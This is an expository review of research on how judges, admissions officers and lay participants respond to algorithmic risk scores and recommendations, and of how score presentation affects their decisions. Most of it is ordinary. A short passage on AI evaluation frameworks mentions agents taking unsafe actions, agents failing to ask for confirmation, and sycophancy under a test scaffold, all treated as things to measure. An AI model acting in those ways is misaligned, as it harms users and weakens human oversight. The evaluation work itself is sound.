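Studies of calculation errors provide more convincing evidence than experiments with dice that a number matters in real cases, but they can't distinguish anchoring from deference. A judge may follow a wrong recommendation because she trusts whoever calculated it, which is reasonable if errors are rare.

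Michelle Vaccaro and Jim Waldo deliberately altered scores from COMPAS, a tool that rates defendants' risk of committing another crime on a ten-point scale. Two groups of online participants rated the same 40 defendants. One group saw every score lowered by three points and the other saw every score raised by three, as far as the scale allowed. The participants' own ratings averaged 3.88 in the first group and 5.96 in the second, so a three-point error in the score shifted their ratings by about one point.

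Vaccaro and Waldo report an average anchoring index of 57%, which is hard to reconcile with those averages. The difference of 2.08 points between the groups is about 35% of a six-point gap. The gap was smaller for defendants near either end of the scale, which raises the index, but a great many defendants would have to be near the ends for it to reach 57%, so a figure nearer 40% seems more likely.

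Participants did not know the scores had been altered, so their predictions probably shifted partly because they trusted the scores, as may have happened with the sentencing guidelines. Whether the cause was trust or anchoring, it is a concern that they passed on a good part of an error they had no way to detect. Genuine scores didn't improve accuracy in a companion experiment. The 75 people who saw only the defendants' profiles predicted reoffending correctly 54.2% of the time, compared with 51.0% for the 75 who also saw the real COMPAS score, a difference that could be due to chance. COMPAS alone was right 65.0% of the time.

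### Does it help to judge first?

If seeing a score early shapes which evidence people consider, they should judge better when they commit to their own estimate before seeing it. Averaging their estimate with the score also cancels some of the error if the two are independent, but not if they simply copied the score.

*When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) models a choice in which an algorithm shortlists its top few items and a person picks one. Both rank the items imperfectly. The paper proves that if their errors are independent, the pair can find the best item more often than either could alone, even when they are equally accurate. If the person anchors on the algorithm's order, the pair does worse instead. The proof establishes the effect of anchoring in this model, but an experiment is needed to find out how often people anchor.

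Fogliato and colleagues ran an experiment with 531 online participants. Each participant assessed 40 offenders from short descriptions, giving a percentage risk of rearrest within three years and a yes-or-no prediction. For 25 of the offenders, about half of the participants saw a risk score alongside the description. The other participants answered first, then saw the score and could revise their answers.

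Answering first makes it possible to calculate the *weight of advice*, the share of the distance to the advice that a person covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate).

Someone who starts at 30%, sees a score of 50% and finishes at 40% has a weight of 0.5. The average weight in this experiment was 0.37. Fogliato and colleagues left out cases where the score was within five points of the first estimate. The ratio is erratic when the gap is that small. For example, a person who went from 48% to 52% after seeing a score of 50% would have a weight of 2. Green and Chen's influence measure has the same form but compares group averages.

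Participants who saw the score at the outset finished an average of 16.1 percentage points from it, compared with 13.3 for those who answered before seeing it. Anchoring should have brought the first group closer to the score than the second. The two groups' yes-or-no predictions disagreed with the score equally often, in 34.6% of cases, and were almost equally accurate, at 57.4% and 57.6%. Fogliato and colleagues concluded that participants did not anchor on the score.

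That conclusion is stronger than the comparison supports. The comparison shows that seeing the score early did not increase its influence, but a score could influence people too much whenever they see it. A separate step for revising an answer also draws attention to the score. Participants who answered before seeing the score said they revised their risk estimates in 59% of cases, against 36% for those who saw it from the start. People typically spent about ten seconds on an assessment, so some of those who saw everything at once may hardly have taken in the score.

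Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reanalyse the data and dispute the finding that the two groups performed alike. For cases where a person's own answer differs from the tool's, they compare how often people side with the tool with how often an ideal decision maker would. Suppose the ideal decision maker would side with the tool in 80 of 100 such cases. Someone who does so in only 50 relies on the tool too little. Someone who does so in 80, but not the right 80, relies on it the right amount but still loses accuracy because they can't tell when the tool is likely to be right.

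By this measure, participants who answered before seeing the score came closer to the ideal amount of reliance but were slightly worse at judging when to trust the tool. Groups with similar accuracy can therefore use a score differently. The reanalysis needs each person's unaided answer, but participants who saw the score at once never gave one for those offenders, so the analyst has to infer it.

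In the reanalysis, people who answered before seeing the score ended up closer to it, and closer to the ideal level of reliance, than people who saw it from the start. The second group was therefore probably using the score too little, at least in their risk estimates. This still doesn't support the idea that seeing a score early makes people rely on it too much.

Other evidence on judging first is mildly favourable. Fogliato and colleagues report that Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, found that people who recorded their own estimate first made better predictions. In Green and Chen's other experiment of that year, participants who said they started from the score did exactly as well as those who said they judged first and then considered the score. Judging first also took Fogliato and colleagues' participants longer, at 14.9 minutes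 for the 40 offenders compared with 11.4.

### A field test in college admissions

The people in these risk-score experiments were amateurs working from short descriptions. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* reports a trial with professionals, the admissions officers of a selective American university, in the 2021–22 cycle. The researchers built two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission from the university's past decisions, one trained on a single year of applications and the other on two. The models predicted about equally well, and each converted its prediction into a decile from 1 to 10. For each of 19,545 applications, the officers saw the decile from one of the two models, chosen at random.

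The design avoids an ethical problem. Deliberately lowering a score, as Vaccaro and Waldo did with old cases, could lead to a real applicant being rejected. Here, each applicant's score came from one of two models, and the researchers had no clear reason to think either model was worse. The models still gave different deciles to 14,305 applicants (73%), with an average gap of about two deciles among those applicants.

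Among those applicants, the university admitted about 4.0% when officers saw the lower of the two scores and 4.4% when they saw the higher. The difference of 0.42 percentage points has a standard error of 0.33, so it could easily be chance. If officers had been following the scores, larger gaps between the models should have produced larger effects, but the estimates switched between positive and negative as the gap grew. Applicants with a 9 or 10 from at least one model had a much better chance of admission, but which score officers saw had no consistent effect for them either.

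Admission rates did rise steadily with the displayed decile. The researchers take this to mean that the scores were meaningful inputs to the decisions, but it doesn't show that the scores influenced the officers. The models predict whom the officers are likely to admit, so the rates would rise with the decile even if no officer looked at it.

### Why did the officers respond so little?

They may have responded more than the experiment could detect. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points, which rules out a large effect in absolute terms. But from a base of 4.0%, an increase of 1.1 points would improve an applicant's chance by more than a quarter, which an applicant would care about.

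The scores also differed less than in the laboratory. Vaccaro and Waldo's two groups saw scores up to six points apart for the same defendant, but only about 220 of the 14,305 applications had a gap of six deciles or more. The researchers point out that officers may have given the score little weight, or substantial weight while ignoring modest differences. In the second case, an officer would treat a 6 and an 8 alike but might still react to a 2 that should have been a 9. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, so it offers little reassurance about a model that makes large errors.

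Much of the contrast with the laboratory may come from comparing decisions with estimates. Fogliato and colleagues' participants moved their risk estimates 37% of the way to the score, but they changed only 10.2% of their yes-or-no predictions. Their agreement with the score's yes-or-no prediction rose only from 61.7% to 65.4%. The university rejected about 19 applicants in 20, so an admissions officer might likewise think slightly better of an applicant with a higher decile and still reject her. Scores can also affect decisions in ways that a test of estimates alone would miss. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) found that seeing a risk score can change how much people care about risk compared with their other aims.

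Professionals usually have aims besides accurate prediction. In the Pennsylvania sentencing records behind Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, judges jailed 68% of drug offenders convicted of felonies and 21% of those convicted of misdemeanours, which are less serious. The two groups' rearrest rates were almost the same, at 47% and 45%. A score could change a judge's estimate of the risk, but not the seriousness of the offence. Admissions officers have to put together a whole class of students, so they may not need the candidate who looks best on paper.

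Expertise is not a very good explanation, since the dice influenced experienced lawyers. In an older experiment by Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale, estate agents and business students toured a house and valued it after reading a booklet with a high or low asking price. The anchoring index was 41% for the agents and 48% for the students, so years of valuing houses made little difference. Not all of that anchoring is bias, because an asking price carries some information.

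The information the officers had about each applicant probably matters more than their experience. They could see the grades, essays and activities that the models used, as well as recommendation letters and school reports that the models did not have. Someone who has read all of this has less to learn from a score than someone who has read only one paragraph about an offender. The officers would then be right to give the score little weight, and the result would not show that they are unusually resistant to anchoring. This is a guess, since nobody has run the same experiment with both short and detailed files.

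The university also gave its officers little reason to follow the score. It presented the decile as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, made no recommendation, and used no threshold to advance or reject applicants. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, found in a bail experiment that paying people for accurate predictions did not make them more sensitive to a machine's advice, but paying them to follow it did. Outside the laboratory, the reward for following advice can be protection from blame. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that recommending leniency to bail judges increased lenient decisions by 50% in marginal cases, which she considers consistent with judges using the recommendation to deflect blame. People with discretion can still use a score selectively. Child-protection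 workers in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) were less likely to follow scores that were wrong.

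## Does it matter how a score is presented?

The way a score is presented can change what people think it means, and in some experiments it also changed what they decided. The evidence is much stronger for understanding than for decisions. Most of the evidence overall comes from volunteers and mock jurors, and several of the best experiments did not ask participants to make a decision.

### Words or numbers

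The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the international body that assesses climate research, gives fixed meanings to phrases such as "likely" and "very unlikely". *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether readers understand the phrases as defined. In the study, 223 volunteers read 13 sentences from an IPCC report, a few of them altered, and estimated the probability the report's authors had in mind. Some volunteers saw only the words, others could also open the IPCC's table of definitions, and the rest saw a numerical range next to each phrase.

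The range helped. Best estimates fell outside the IPCC's definitions 53% of the time when the text contained only words, and 41% of the time when it also gave ranges. The median estimates show where readers went wrong:

| Phrase | IPCC's definition | Words only in the text | Words and a range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 33% | 24% |
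| Very unlikely | under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Budescu and colleagues found that readers who saw no numbers gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same median estimate. Even among readers who were shown a numerical range, more than half put "very unlikely" above 10%. A few sentences contained a confusing double negative, but this probably isn't the main reason for these results, since there were no systematic differences between sentences that used the same phrase.

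Giving readers a separate table of definitions did little to change how they interpreted probability phrases. When volunteers stated the lowest and highest probabilities a phrase could mean, 13.5% of those ranges fell wholly within the IPCC's definition if they had the table, compared with 6.1% if they didn't. If an organisation defines its risk levels in an appendix, most readers will probably go on using their own definitions.

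*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a later survey with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people took the IPCC's probability phrases, such as "very likely", to mean something closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical ranges with the phrases again brought interpretations closer to the intended meaning. Budescu also suggests moving the definitions towards ordinary usage. Cut-offs based on how Americans use the words matched about 40% of British and Australian readers' interpretations, compared with 26% for the IPCC's own cut-offs. The drawback is that a wider range for "very likely" would give a careful reader less information.

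These experiments measured comprehension only, and a reader who misjudges a probability may still make the same decision.

### What a band hides

Suppose a score is the percentage chance of harm, and an agency labels anything below 50 "low" and anything else "high". A score of 51 then gets the same label as 69, which is 18 points away, but a different label from 49, which is two points away.

People who see only a "low" or "high" label have to guess the score behind it. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the bands divide at 50, the sensible guess is the band's average, about 25 for low and 75 for high. Scores of 49 and 51 then seem about 50 points apart instead of two, and scores of 51 and 69 seem the same.

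How much it matters whether an official sees a score or only a label depends on her own threshold. If "high" starts at 50%, an official who would restrict a product at a 50% risk needs only the label. An official who would restrict at 60% should restrict a product scored 69% and allow one scored 51%, but both are labelled "high". Whoever set the cutoff at 50% has in effect pushed her towards their own view of how bad it is to restrict a safe product or allow a dangerous one. Some labels also come with a recommendation, as in Kentucky's bail system, which makes it hard to tell whether people respond to the label or the recommendation.

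Labels can mislead people about the size of a risk without changing their decisions. *Communicating violence risk during testimony* describes an experiment in which 155 people who had served on criminal juries assessed a hypothetical defendant. According to Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability*, those who received only a category severely overestimated his risk, but their sentencing and release decisions did not differ from those of participants who saw other formats.

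*Risk assessment communication difficulties* (Krauss, Cook and Klapatch, 2018) compared verbal categories with numerical probabilities in a mock hearing on whether to commit a sex offender. The level of risk affected verdicts only when jurors received it as a category. One possible reason is that jurors may not know whether a given percentage is high for this kind of offender. A category such as "high" removes that uncertainty, but it makes jurors depend on the judgment of whoever chose the word.

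Different tools also use the same words for different levels of risk. In the United States, the Council of State Governments' Justice Center developed a five-level system to standardise the language. *Critical considerations in the development and interpretation of common risk language* (Hogan, 2020) critically reviews that system. A shared vocabulary could make labels from different tools easier to compare, but cases just either side of a boundary between levels would still look more different than they are.

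### The same probability in another form

Presentation still influences decisions when an exact probability replaces a label. In *The Effect of Framing Actuarial Risk Probabilities on Involuntary Civil Commitment Decisions*, Scurich and John (2011) asked people whether to commit a man to an institution against his will. People generally chose commitment when they read that he had a 26% probability of violence, but release when the same risk was presented as a 74% probability of no violence. The difference was greatest at moderate levels of risk.

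The way a risk is presented affects professionals' decisions too. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) found that clinicians were more likely to keep a patient in hospital if they read that 20 out of 100 such patients would be violent than if they read that violence was 20% likely. One explanation is that people can picture 20 violent patients more easily than a probability. *Communicating Violence Risk* reports research designed to test this explanation.

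These results are easier to interpret than a shift towards an informative score, because the two versions give the same risk and the consequences of a mistake are the same. Someone who would commit a person under one wording and release them under the other must be wrong in one of the two cases. *Communicating the Risk of Violent and Offending Behavior* (Hilton, Scurich and Helmus, 2015) reviewed this research alongside work on medical risk and concluded that both framing and skill with numbers affect how people understand and apply risk information. Printing both versions, 26 violent and 74 not violent, would at least prevent the writer from choosing the one that favours a particular decision.

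### A single estimate or a range

A range is most useful to someone who can wait or gather more evidence. Suppose an agency restricts products with more than a 20% risk of harm, and its average estimate for one product is 18%. If the plausible range runs from 17% to 19%, more testing is pointless. If it runs from 5% to 40%, an agency that has to decide today should still allow the product, because the average is below the threshold. If the agency can wait, another test could easily change that decision and may be worth its cost.

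Organisations sometimes leave out ranges for fear of losing trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. People noticed the stated uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. This is reassuring for publishers of official statistics, but a supplier competing for a contract may have more to fear, since a buyer could still prefer a rival that gives a single number without a range.

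Readers pay attention to the width of a range. In the 2009 IPCC experiment, half of the groups shown ranges saw the IPCC's full ranges and half saw narrower ones. For "very likely", readers' own ranges were typically 23 points wide if they saw the full range and 11 if they saw the narrower one. Their best estimates agreed with the IPCC's definitions about equally often, at 53% and 55% respectively, so the narrower ranges made readers more precise but not noticeably more accurate.

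### When to show the score

Fogliato and colleagues found that people were about equally accurate whether they saw a score before or after making a judgement. A more ambitious approach is to show the score only when it is likely to help. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) began with data from an earlier bail experiment in which people judged first and then saw a score. People's own estimates had been more accurate than the score in 36% of cases, and seeing the score made 32% of those estimates worse, or about one in nine of all estimates.

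Noti and Chen trained a program on 6,250 past predictions to recognise when the score was likely to be closer to the truth than the person's estimate. They then asked 1,096 online participants to each estimate the risk that 50 defendants would break the terms of their release. Participants always made an estimate before any score appeared, and the groups differed in when they saw the score. Accuracy is again 1 minus the squared error.

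| When participants saw the score | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 |
| In randomly chosen cases | 0.755 |
| In every case | 0.770 |
| When the program expected it to help | 0.781 |
| Only when it really was more accurate | 0.825 |

No real system could match the bottom row, because it requires knowing the outcomes in advance. The program showed the score in 37% of cases and was right about whether to show it 74% of the time. The improvement over showing every score is small, and the algorithm alone did better still, at about 0.80. When errors were not squared, participants helped by the program did better than the algorithm alone, at 0.622 versus about 0.60.

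Selective advice led participants to make fewer false alarms but miss more violations, a change that the overall figures don't show. Noti and Chen counted estimates above 30% as high risk. Participants who saw every score wrongly classed 38.0% of defendants who kept their terms as high risk and missed 41.8% of those who broke them. Participants given selective advice wrongly classed 22.9% as high risk and missed 51.4%. About a third of the defendants broke their terms, so among 1,000 defendants, participants given selective advice would wrongly flag about 100 fewer people and miss about 30 more violations. That is an improvement only if one considers a missed violation less than about three times as bad as a false alarm.

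People also followed the score more readily when they saw it less often. When their own estimate differed from the score, they adopted the exact score 73.5% of the time with selective advice, compared with 30.5% when it appeared in every case. The rate was 68.3% when the score appeared at random, so people weren't responding only to the program's good timing. Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect, although their experiment can't rule out other causes for the gap between groups. If rare advice is more persuasive, a wrong score will also do more damage when it appears.

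Seeing a score every time affected even the estimates people made before they saw it. The algorithm never predicted a risk of zero. Participants without advice predicted zero in 10.5% of cases, and those estimates were more accurate than their estimates were on average. Participants with selective advice also kept predicting zero, but those who saw every score almost stopped, so people who learn from a score can also pick up its weaknesses.

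Another option is to make people think before they can accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 participants. One showed the advice only on request, one required people to give their own answer first, and one made them wait. People accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than when they were simply shown the advice and an explanation. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, and the benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

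Asking people to judge a case before they see its score, or showing them scores only selectively, is hard to introduce in a busy office. Fogliato and colleagues' participants took nearly a third longer when they judged first. Selective advice saves none of that time, because the program needs an initial estimate for every case. It also needs many past decisions with known outcomes, which a bail court may have but a company deciding whether to release a new AI model doesn't. The participants in Noti and Chen's experiment were online workers, who didn't have to explain a missing score to a defendant or lawyer.

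### Replacing the number with a profile

Some researchers want evaluations of AI systems to report a profile of results instead of one score, as in the table that Gringras proposes. He also borrows a measure from medicine, the *number needed to harm*, which is how many people must receive a treatment for one more of them to be harmed. It is 1 divided by the increase in the rate of harm. The scaffold that splits questions into parts lowered measured safety by 7.3 percentage points overall, so its number needed to harm is 1 / 0.073, or about 14, meaning one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

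This is easier to picture than 7.3 points, though the experiment with clinicians suggests that making a risk easier to picture may also make people more cautious. The figure of 14 is an average, and it hides the scaffold's opposite effects on Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 in the sycophancy test. A buyer therefore needs a separate number for each model and kind of harm. The numbers also come from test questions, which may be much harder or easier than a customer's ordinary requests.

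*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a profile with eight dimensions: capability, robustness, safety, fairness, transparency, governance, human oversight and efficiency. Each measurement falls into a band from 0 (unacceptable) to 4 (excellent) and has a confidence interval. A dimension with no suitable test is marked "not applicable" instead of zero.

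The framework allows a weighted total when a decision calls for one, but evaluators have to declare and justify the weights before scoring. This should stop a supplier from trying different weights until its own product comes first, as it could with the slider on EuroSafeAI's dashboard. The safeguard is weaker if the underlying test results are already public, because the supplier can work out which weights favor its product before declaring them.

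Three vetoes override the normal bands. If at least 40% of a benchmark is contaminated, meaning the model may have seen its questions in training, the result doesn't count. An agent that takes unsafe actions at a rate of 20% or more gets a 0 for safety. An agent that asks for confirmation in less than 80% of the cases where it should gets at most a 1 for oversight.

Raza and colleagues intend the vetoes to stop a total from hiding a critical failure, but capping the score for one dimension doesn't ensure this. With equal weights, a system that scores 0 for safety and 4 for everything else would still average 3.5, halfway between good and excellent. A buyer who uses the total also needs a rule to reject any system that scores 0 for safety. The vetoes also have fixed cutoffs, so an agent with an unsafe-action rate of 19% avoids the safety veto.

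Nobody appears to have tested whether either proposal improves decisions. Gringras tested models, not the people who choose them, and Raza and colleagues leave empirical validation as a next step. The 21 volunteers who tried EuroSafeAI's dashboard reported how well they understood it, which doesn't show whether it would improve their decisions. A useful trial would give some buyers a composite and others a profile of the same models, then compare their choices with how the models performed in use. Buyers given eight bands and eight intervals might choose better, or they might average the bands into a composite themselves.

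## What happened when judges were given risk scores?

Judges who received risk scores usually changed only a few of their decisions, and in several places the change faded. None of the stronger studies found a clear fall in crime. The largest effect on decisions was in Kentucky, where the legislature attached a recommendation to a score that judges could already see.

### How a record becomes a recommendation

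Most of these tools are checklists. In Kentucky in 2011, court officers gave each arrested person points for facts such as missed court dates, pending cases and the seriousness of the current charge. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The officer then phoned a judge and might mention the risk level, but not the points. The judge decided on bail within a few minutes.

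Someone also has to decide what action each risk band calls for. Kentucky's legislature set this in law. In Travis County, Texas, officers often turn the score into a recommendation, which they pass to the judge if they favour release. At sentencing in Virginia, a low score gets a non-violent offender recommended for *diversion*, an alternative to jail or prison, and a high score raises the top of a sex offender's recommended sentencing range.

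The tools predict moderately well. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, cites AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

### A recommendation without new information

Before June 2011, Kentucky judges could hear a defendant's risk band, but discussing it was optional. A new bail law then required them to consider it and recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. A judge who disagreed only had to give a reason, and "flight risk" was enough.

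Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, studied more than a million Kentucky cases. A state law requiring judges to consider risk scores significantly changed how they set bail, but pretrial release rose only a little, and the changes eroded over time. Bail decisions can change more than release does because some people who no longer had to pay bail would have paid it and gone home anyway.

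Albright set out to separate the effects of the law's two changes. She used about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, excluding offences for which the law also directed police to stop making arrests. Before the reform, 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants got *lenient bail*, which required no money. After it, that share rose by 15 percentage points, or about half, relative to the share for high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation.

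She then looked at the boundary between moderate and high risk. After the reform, defendants who scored just below 14 were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above. The recommendation changed at that boundary, but so did the risk label the judge heard, and defendants just above it were more likely to have a felony conviction. Those other two differences also existed before the reform, when the gap in lenient bail was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation. Since 16% of defendants who scored 14 got lenient bail, that is an increase of about 40%.

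Part of the 6.2 points could still come from judges hearing the risk band more often once the law required it. To estimate how much, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the band changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap there was 9.9 points after the reform and about 2 points smaller before it, which suggests that judges had already been using the band in about 80% of cases.

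If the label caused the whole 6.5-point gap before the reform and judges used it in 80% of cases, its full effect would be 6.5 / 0.8, or about 8.1 points. Using the label in every case would then add 1.6 points. The recommendation would account for the remaining 4.6 of the 6.2 points, an increase of about 29%. Albright therefore puts the recommendation's effect at 30% to 40% for marginal cases, with the unadjusted figure of about 40% as the upper bound.

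She also checked people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. A judge learns almost nothing from hearing that such a person is low risk, yet lenient bail became about 15 points more common for this group too.

### Why would a recommendation matter by itself?

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation makes a mistake less costly for the judge. In her model, a judge who releases someone faces blame if that person offends or misses court. A judge who sets money bail risks a different cost, that of keeping someone in jail. The judge sets bail when

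p × B > d × J,

where p is the chance of misconduct after release, B is the blame for it, d is the chance that money bail leads to detention, and J is the cost to the judge of detaining someone.

Suppose d is one half, J is 1 and B is 5. The judge will set bail for anyone whose risk is above 10%. If the law recommends release, and B falls to 2.5 because the judge can cite the legislature's recommendation, the threshold rises to 20%. A defendant with a 15% risk is now released without bail, even though the judge's estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

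The Kentucky result is strong evidence against the idea that recommendations influence judges only by giving them information, because judges already had most of the information. It is weaker evidence that judges followed the recommendations to avoid blame. They may have respected the legislature's view, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason, and either would produce the same rise. Albright calls her results consistent with reduced liability, and they don't support a much stronger claim.

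Her examples suggest that judges and other officials do worry about blame. During New York City's recent bail reforms, judges routinely announced that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. After a person released on low bail in Milwaukee committed a lethal crime, the district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail had not matched the risk assessment.

Albright also cites a study of United States immigration detention, where releases fell by half after the agency removed release recommendations from its algorithm. The algorithm's predictions changed at the same time, so the effect of the recommendations can't be separated from the effect of the predictions, as it can in Kentucky.

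### A change that lasted two months

Travis County began using risk scores on 14 January 2013 without advertising the date, and by the next day officers were scoring most people booked into its jail. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, compared people booked just before and just after the change. Release without a financial bond rose by 6.5% and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but neither effect lasted beyond two months. Violent crime before trial did not increase, though there were some signs that non-violent crime did.

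In the working version of the paper, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2018) found the changes mainly among poor defendants. This would be expected if the policy replaced money bail with release, since people who can afford bail may get out either way. The comparison measures the combined effect of everything that started that day, including the new interview and the officers' recommendations, so it can't isolate how much judges responded to the score.

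The quick decline is surprising because Texas judges had seemed to want such a tool. In a survey that the working paper cites, 55% of pretrial judges said the lack of validated risk assessment was a barrier to informed release decisions. Judges may stop using a tool after its launch even if they wanted it.

Kentucky's gains also shrank, with more than half of the initial rise in releases gone by 2016, according to Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices*. Still, the effect lasted longer than the change in Texas. Albright's 15-point estimate is an average over the two years after the reform, so the effect can't have vanished within a few months. One difference is that Kentucky's legislature wrote the recommendation into law and required judges to give a reason for departing from it, whereas in Travis County a court officer made the recommendation.

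### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia's courts began using risk scores at sentencing in the early 2000s, mainly to keep low-risk, non-violent offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders whose scores fell just above or just below the cut-offs.

Non-violent offenders who narrowly qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who narrowly missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Sex offenders who scored just above the cut-off for a higher recommended maximum sentence were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than those just below it, and their sentences were 34% longer. The recommendations therefore influenced sentencing, though judges diverted fewer than half of the non-violent offenders who qualified.

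Stevenson and Doleac estimated the policy's overall effect by comparing eligible and ineligible offenders before and after it began. Non-violent offenders went to jail or prison about as often as before, and for about as long, but judges had shifted punishment from people with low scores to people with high ones. If the scores had helped judges identify the most dangerous people, reoffending should have fallen, but the study found no robust evidence that it did. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

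Age partly explains the disappointing results. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them higher scores, but judges have long been more lenient with young people because they consider them less to blame. If judges had followed every recommendation, young offenders' chance of jail or prison would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older offenders, and their relative sentence length would have risen by 53%. The actual increases were 4 percentage points and 12%.

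Judges at sentencing have to consider how much punishment someone deserves as well as their risk, so this leniency may not be a failure to use good evidence. Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier studies may have counted decisions made for that reason as prediction errors, and so exaggerated the gains from replacing judges with an algorithm.

They considered two other explanations for why crime didn't fall. One was that prison makes high-risk people more likely to offend later, which would cancel the benefit of locking them up. But in their data, imprisonment reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. The other was that reoffending is hard to predict. Even a tool they built under ideal conditions explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended, although it could still sort many offenders by risk.

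### Two randomised trials

Results are available from two randomised trials with judges, both of which tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) together with its local recommendation. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a clerk numbered cases in order of arrival, and the court official deciding on bail received the PSA if the number was even. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from the first year and found little overall effect on decisions. Officials released people on a signature, without cash, 705 times with the PSA and 705 times without it.

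Some decisions changed even though the totals were equal. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared each decision with the tool's recommendation, using slightly updated data. Imai and colleagues did the same in their 2026 paper for a newer trial covering 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. The figures below are percentages of all cases in each group.

| Recommendation and decision | Dane, PSA hidden | Dane, PSA shown | Utah, PSA hidden | Utah, PSA shown |
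|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release recommended, release ordered | 54.1 | 57.3 | 13.3 | 18.0 |
| Release recommended, cash bail set | 9.4 | 7.4 | 52.7 | 46.1 |
| Cash bail recommended, cash bail set | 15.8 | 18.2 | 29.0 | 30.3 |
| Cash bail recommended, release ordered | 20.7 | 17.1 | 5.0 | 5.6 |

In Dane County, the official's agreement with the tool rose from 69.9% to 75.5%. The official set cash bail less often when the tool recommended release and more often when it recommended cash, so the two changes cancelled out in the overall cash bail rate. In Utah, agreement rose similarly, from 42.3% to 48.3%, but nearly all the change was towards release. The share of people released without cash bail rose from 18.3% to 23.6%, far more than chance would produce.

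The trials ran under very different conditions. Utah judges worked alone from an online file containing the charges, a short police statement and any criminal history they chose to look up. Dane County held hearings, and the prosecution and defence could see the PSA whenever the official could, so some of its effect there may have come through the lawyers' arguments.

Utah judges usually set cash bail even when they saw that the tool recommended release. They did so in about 72% of these cases, compared with about 80% when they didn't see the recommendation. In Dane County, the tool was harsher than the official. PBS Wisconsin describes a hearing there in which the official called the decision "a close call" and then followed the assessment. If that is typical, the tool mainly affects cases the official finds difficult, and those may be few.

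Dane County's final results cover the full trial, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) describes the changes in decisions as modest. Its clearest example is people who scored 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity. Officials released 45% of them on a signature when the PSA was available and 58% when it wasn't. Most of the difference came from officials with the PSA setting bail of $500 or less more often.

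Showing judges the PSA had no measurable effect on later outcomes. In the group with the PSA, 28% of people were accused of a new offence before their case ended, compared with 27% in the other group. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities didn't differ measurably either. The published Utah figures imply that about 17% of people were rearrested within two years when judges saw the PSA and 16% when they didn't, a difference that could easily be chance.

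Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the PSA may not have separated risks well in Dane County, since people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. But this evidence is limited to people who spent at least a day out of jail. If officials held the riskiest people or supervised them more closely, even a score that separated risks well would look less accurate.

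Their other explanation is that bail rarely changes behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave if released on a signature but not if given bail. The score changed the decision for 13 of every 100 people who scored 5. If those 13 were typical, bail would make a difference to fewer than one of them. Better predictions could then hardly produce a visible fall in crime, although they might still spare people needless bail.

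These results are much less favorable than the early publicity for the PSA. The Arnold Foundation's *Results from the First Six Months of the Public Safety Assessment* (2014) claimed that Kentucky's courts had cut crime among released defendants by close to 15% while releasing more people. The foundation had funded the tool's development, and a six-month fall in crime could have many causes.

Less rigorous studies also tend to report more favourable results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which the odds of incarceration with risk assessment were 0.63 times the odds without it. If half of defendants would otherwise have been incarcerated, that would reduce the share to about 39%, a much larger change than either trial found. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

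### Poor, Black and young defendants

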